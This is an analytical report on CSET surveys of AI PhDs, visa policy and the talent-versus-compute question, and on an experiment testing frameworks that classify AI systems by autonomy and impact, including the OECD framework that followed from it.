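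In testimony to Congress in March 2026, Neufeld (2026) argued that these visas mainly retain people already in the country, since the recruiting happens at universities. This makes recent PhDs a sensible group to survey, but researchers can learn little from them about people who were put off coming to study.

Visa rules may shape the career preferences that Aiken measured. Oschinski et al. (2025) note that universities get preferential access to H-1B visas, and that leaving academia or starting a company creates visa obstacles. They cite studies in which longer backlogs pushed more scientists into "settling for academia". In Aiken's survey, noncitizens were more likely than citizens to consider founding a small company, so some of those at universities may have been there because of their visas.

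### Is talent what AI research lacks?

The case for keeping foreign PhDs is stronger if AI research is short of skilled people than if it is mainly short of computer chips. Aiken and four colleagues at CSET examined which shortage limits research more in *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the same survey in more detail. The team compiled one list of authors at US institutions from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and another of industry researchers found through LinkedIn. The two lists held about 31,000 email addresses. The team received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, mostly in June and July 2022. If they wrote to every address, just over 1 percent completed the survey.

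Of these researchers, 90 percent said "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52 percent for "large amounts of compute" (computing power). The wording favors talent, because almost any research needs specialized knowledge but only some needs a lot of computing power. When the team asked what people would spend money on first if their budget doubled, 52 percent chose hiring and about a fifth chose computing power. This question also favored talent, because the 52 percent combines two answers, one for hiring researchers and one for hiring programmers or engineers.

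The problems researchers had already run into are better evidence. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing power. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing power, and the heaviest users worried most about future access. CSET's conclusion that computing power is not "an all-purpose lever" for AI progress is therefore reasonable. *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's online archive of the survey materials, reports that adding 47 responses collected through personal networks did not change the core results.

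The survey's timing is a bigger problem, because the team finished months before the release of ChatGPT, when large language models were still one specialty among many. Musser (2023), the brief's lead author, warned in The Hill against designing policy around "a few important but anomalous language models". Such models have since become central to the field and are no longer anomalous.

Newer research on language models is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, and a survey of 229 first authors. More computing power was associated with more citations, though successful groups may also find it easier to get chips. Lawfare attributed the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with relatively modest resources, mainly to its talent. One company's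 success can't settle how much talent matters across the field, but it shows that the question remained open for language models too.

### Use of the surveys in Washington

The clearest citations come from researchers and advocates. *Skilled and Mobile*, by Zwetsloot and colleagues, cites both PhD briefs, which Zwetsloot also helped write. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors more high-skilled immigration, cites the PhD survey in a paper on visa barriers. Oschinski et al. submitted that paper to the federal government in 2025, which is the most direct documented route from Aiken's data to officials. CSET reports that Politico cited the computing survey in a newsletter about AI regulation.

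CSET later published the results of a question from the PhD survey that the two briefs had left out. The team had asked a random half of respondents to rank five resources that a country needs to build its AI talent. Seventy-seven percent ranked a strong university and research system first or second. The resource most often ranked last was "policies and culture friendly to foreign talent." CSET, which has long recommended immigration reform, presented the ranking as further support for its workforce proposals. The ranking supports the proposals on universities much better than those on immigration, though respondents who ranked foreign talent policies last may still favor them.

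The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defense, apparently reached similar conclusions from different evidence. *Technical Talent in Government*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, argues that a bigger obstacle to hiring technologists than pay is the perception, often correct, that it is hard to do meaningful work in government with modern tools. The PhDs Aiken surveyed said similar things about growth and research freedom. The commissioners attribute their point to staff discussions with two Defense Department groups in May 2019, six months before Aiken's survey began.

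Their immigration proposals also fit her findings. In NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021), they call for a green card for every foreign graduate with a science or engineering PhD from an accredited American university who has a job offer in the field and poses no security risk. They would also double the number of employment-based green cards. None of the 34 endnotes to these and the accompanying education proposals cites Aiken's surveys. The commission did know CSET's work, since its *Draft Final Report* (2021) cites a CSET study of automated cyberattacks. The general idea was also already circulating. In 2020, a House Armed Services Committee task force recommended attracting and retaining foreign scientists and engineers, according to the Institute for Progress.

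The defense survey mostly influenced other surveys, including RAND's. Ryseff, who led the RAND survey, also worked on CSET's *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, which concluded that the Defense Department's strategies for finding technical staff "may not be appropriately targeted". That conclusion fits Aiken's evidence that many AI professionals know little about the department, but it shows only that the two agree.

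No one can show that any of these surveys affected a particular hiring rule, visa rule or defense contract. There was little immigration legislation for them to affect. Zwetsloot (2021) complained that a consensus for reform had "yet to be turned into action", and four years later Neufeld wrote that the law on permanent residency had barely changed since 1990.

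## The experiment on classifying AI systems

Aiken ran her experiment on sorting AI systems into categories in late 2020, a few months after the defense survey.

### Why governments wanted categories

A program that plays a board game and one that shoots down missiles may both count as AI, but only the second needs close oversight. By 2021 governments were looking for ways to tell such systems apart. The European Commission had proposed a law that would regulate AI according to its risk, and Canada already used a questionnaire to score the impact of automated decisions. US agencies were compiling inventories of their AI systems, but these would be of little use if every office described its systems in its own terms.

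In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) preferred classifying systems to searching for a universal definition of AI, which she thought might be impossible to find. A definition can only be used to decide whether something counts as AI. A classification framework lets people compare systems by listing characteristics that matter for policy, such as autonomy, and giving each a fixed set of levels.

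CSET developed its frameworks with two partners. Frameworks A, B and C came out of discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted a framework to support its AI strategy. Framework D was an early version of one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards. Homeland Security officials also sat on the OECD's working group, which took some of its ideas from the department's talks with CSET.

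Aiken was not a neutral tester, because she helped draft the OECD framework and her CSET colleague Dewey Murdick co-chaired the working group. But none of the four frameworks looked good in her results, so she probably did not bias the test in their favor.

### Four frameworks and a game of Go

| Framework | What people classified | Levels of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Autonomy and impact | High, medium, low, none |
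| B | Autonomy and impact | Significant, some, minimal |
| C | Autonomy and impact | Action, decision, perception |
| D | Nine dimensions, including autonomy and impact | High, medium, low |

Under A, B and C, a system has high impact if its decisions could lead to death, a violation of civil rights or a grave risk to national security. Medium impact covers lesser harms, such as financial loss, and low impact means little or no effect.

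C's autonomy labels describe what the system does by itself. A system with "action" autonomy decides and acts without a human. One with "decision" autonomy makes a prediction or recommendation that a human then acts on, and one with "perception" autonomy only flags information for a human to evaluate. In the questionnaire CSET put online, B has exactly the same definitions under vaguer labels.

Framework D also covers the industry that uses the system, whether it performs a critical activity, who operates it, how it collects data, how the data are structured, how it acquires its capabilities and what tasks it performs. Its question about impact also differs, because people choose among an effect on fundamental rights, an effect on well-being and no effect, so they judge the kind of harm more than its severity.

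Aiken's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Under framework A it has high autonomy, because it chooses its moves without human help, and low impact, because nothing is at stake beyond the game. A virtual assistant that helps people navigate a website gets the same classification. The Aegis missile defense system also has high autonomy, but its impact is high. A regulator could therefore leave AlphaGo Zero alone and concentrate on systems like Aegis.

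### Who took the test

Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. They were not AI professionals, and only 13 percent reported high familiarity with AI. She wanted a framework that both the public and officials could understand. Each person read about one framework and used it to classify three to five systems, each described in a few sentences. The survey took just under 11 minutes on average.

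In September 2020, 182 people used framework A. About half of them, chosen at random, could consult a one-page table (the rubric) that summarized every combination of autonomy and impact. In December, another 179 people each used framework B, C or D, assigned at random, and all of them could consult a summary.

Aiken reports 1,831 classifications, 910 from the first round and 921 from the second. The second number looks slightly too high. If 179 people classified at most five systems each, they could have produced no more than 895, and those using D had only three to classify. The total may include classifications by people who didn't finish.

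Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65 percent of people gave the same answer, and as accurate if at least 65 percent gave the experts' answer. If 70 out of 100 people say a system has high impact, their classification is consistent, but it is accurate only if the experts also said the impact was high.

### Impact was easier than autonomy

People using framework C classified 7 of 16 dimensions consistently (44 percent), counting autonomy and impact separately for each of eight systems. People using framework D classified 32 of 63 consistently (51 percent). But seven of D's nine dimensions appear in no other framework, and some were easier to classify, such as the yes-or-no question about critical activities. For autonomy and impact alone, people using D were consistent on 6 of 14 (43 percent), almost the same rate as with C.

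C looks better if accuracy counts as well. All seven of its consistent results matched the experts, compared with only four of D's six.

Autonomy was harder to classify than impact under every framework. With framework C, people agreed on the impact of five of the eight systems but on the autonomy of only two. The average person using C matched the experts on 73 percent of impact questions and 48 percent of autonomy questions. Guessing among the three levels would have matched about 33 percent. People using framework D did not classify any system's autonomy both consistently and accurately.

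People also did poorly on technical questions. For three of the seven systems, their answers about the structure of the data were no better than random. They consistently identified how a system acquires its capabilities only for AlphaGo Zero. They did better on questions about context, such as which industry uses a credit-scoring system, though they were reluctant to call any AI system's work non-critical.

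The rubric helped people using framework A. Those without it matched the experts on only 43 percent of questions, significantly less than those who had it. This is the experiment's best-supported finding, because both groups used the same framework in the same round and the rubric was randomly assigned. However, each person gave ten of the 1,820 answers, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if each answer came from a different person. Aiken also used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and so makes significance easier to reach.

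### How far to trust the comparisons

Comparisons between A and the other frameworks are much less reliable. Different people used A, three months earlier and on a partly different set of systems. AlphaGo Zero was not among the systems tested with A, although Aiken uses A to explain it. People using B and C, unlike those using A, saw worked examples with the correct answers. Any of these differences could have raised the scores for B and C.

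Aiken claims that descriptive labels such as "action" help people judge autonomy. Comparing C with B is the fairest test, because the two have identical definitions and people were randomly assigned to use one or the other. But the small improvement in autonomy was mainly between A and the other two frameworks. C's lead over B came mostly from impact, which both frameworks worded the same way. New labels for autonomy are unlikely to make people agree more about impact, so chance is a better explanation. CSET's own summary, in the OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, more cautiously reports "some evidence" for the labels.

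People's trouble with autonomy also looks severe or moderate depending on the threshold for consistency. Only about 30 people classified each system with each version of A, so chance could move a percentage by 17 points in either direction. When Aiken lowered the threshold from 65 percent to just over 50 percent, the number of systems with consistent autonomy classifications rose from one to three out of seven under D, and from two to at least five out of eight under C.

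Aiken calls accuracy the weaker measure because the experts disagreed among themselves. Usually three to five experts, including CSET researchers and members of the OECD group, classified each system, and her team combined their answers into one.

The public may have been right in at least two cases where it disagreed with the experts. One involved Caster, a program that predicts harmful interactions between drugs, which scientists then evaluate. Of the people using D, 76 percent gave Caster medium autonomy, while the experts chose low. The questionnaire defined medium autonomy as providing "predictions or recommendations for human action", which fits Caster well. The experts also classified a credit-scoring system as non-critical, while most of the public called it critical. OECD experts also chose critical when they classified a credit-scoring system for the published framework.

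Aiken also recruited 11 US government officials. They matched the experts on 58 percent of questions, compared with 52 percent for the public, but with so few officials the gap could easily be due to chance. It is unclear how well officials would do in practice, because an agency classifying its own software would know far more about it than a few sentences can convey, but unlike the Mechanical Turk participants, it may have a reason to understate the software's impact.

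### What the OECD published

The OECD published the finished framework, the *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, in February 2022. It has five dimensions instead of D's four broad headings. The dimensions are People & Planet, Economic Context, Data & Input, AI Model, and Task & Output, and they contain 37 criteria, compared with the nine that Aiken tested.

The OECD credits Aiken as one of the people who researched and drafted key sections, and states in a note under its table of survey results that the analysis builds on her study. The note wrongly dates the study to 2019, before she had run it, and the reference list misspells her name as "Aikens".

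That table reports a separate survey from June 2021, in which the OECD invited the public to try a draft of the framework. Of more than 850 surveys submitted, 151 contained a complete classification of one of seven example systems. Many of these respondents worked in AI, statistics or technology policy, yet average agreement about autonomy was only 56 percent, among the lowest of any criterion. Lack of expertise therefore probably wasn't the only reason Aiken's respondents struggled with autonomy. The OECD survey is also weak evidence, since one of the systems was classified by only seven people.

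The OECD responded to the low agreement by marking 13 criteria for use only "where objective and consistent information is available". These include the structure of the data but not autonomy, even though people agreed less about autonomy.

The OECD rewrote the levels of autonomy, borrowing from research on aviation. A system now has low autonomy if it acts only when a human agrees, medium autonomy if it acts unless a human vetoes it, and high autonomy if it acts without human involvement. A fourth level covers systems that cannot act. These definitions are more concrete than the ones in D, so Aiken's results do not show how well people would apply them.

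### Use since 2022, and the problem of general-purpose models

Evidence that governments use the framework directly is limited. In 2022 the OECD reported that two British health bodies were adapting it to decide which medical technologies to assess. In August 2026 the OECD was still recommending the 2022 version for inventories and risk assessment.

The classification framework's clearest recent use is in reporting accidents and other harms involving AI. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out what governments should record about each case. The OECD drew on the classification framework and three other sources to compile 88 possible criteria, then cut them to 29. By late 2021, CSET's annotators had already used D's dimensions to classify more than 100 systems described in news reports of AI incidents.

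The OECD's definition of an AI system has been adopted more widely than its classification framework. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces the definitions in the European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI law back to the OECD's. But the European Union classifies systems by its own levels of risk.

General-purpose models fit the framework poorly. The OECD concluded from its 2021 survey that the framework works best for specific applications, because respondents agreed less about broad systems such as voice assistants. The OECD's experts had to pick one use to classify GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that can serve almost any industry. They chose creative writing, and so classified the model as having low autonomy and no critical function. They noted that an application giving medical advice would need different treatment, even if it ran on the same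 model. A company that sells a general-purpose model therefore cannot classify it once for all its customers.

Governments have mostly used other tools for these models. Cavello and colleagues explain that European rules rely partly on the computing power used to train a model, which a regulator can check without knowing how customers will use the model. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a framework for developers of advanced AI to report voluntarily on how they manage risks. The OECD has released a trial set of AI Capability Indicators that compare AI with human abilities.

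Researchers have also drawn up new categories. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies general-purpose AI by six characteristics, including its scale, the variety of its tasks and its use as a foundation for other systems. The list also includes potential impact but not autonomy.
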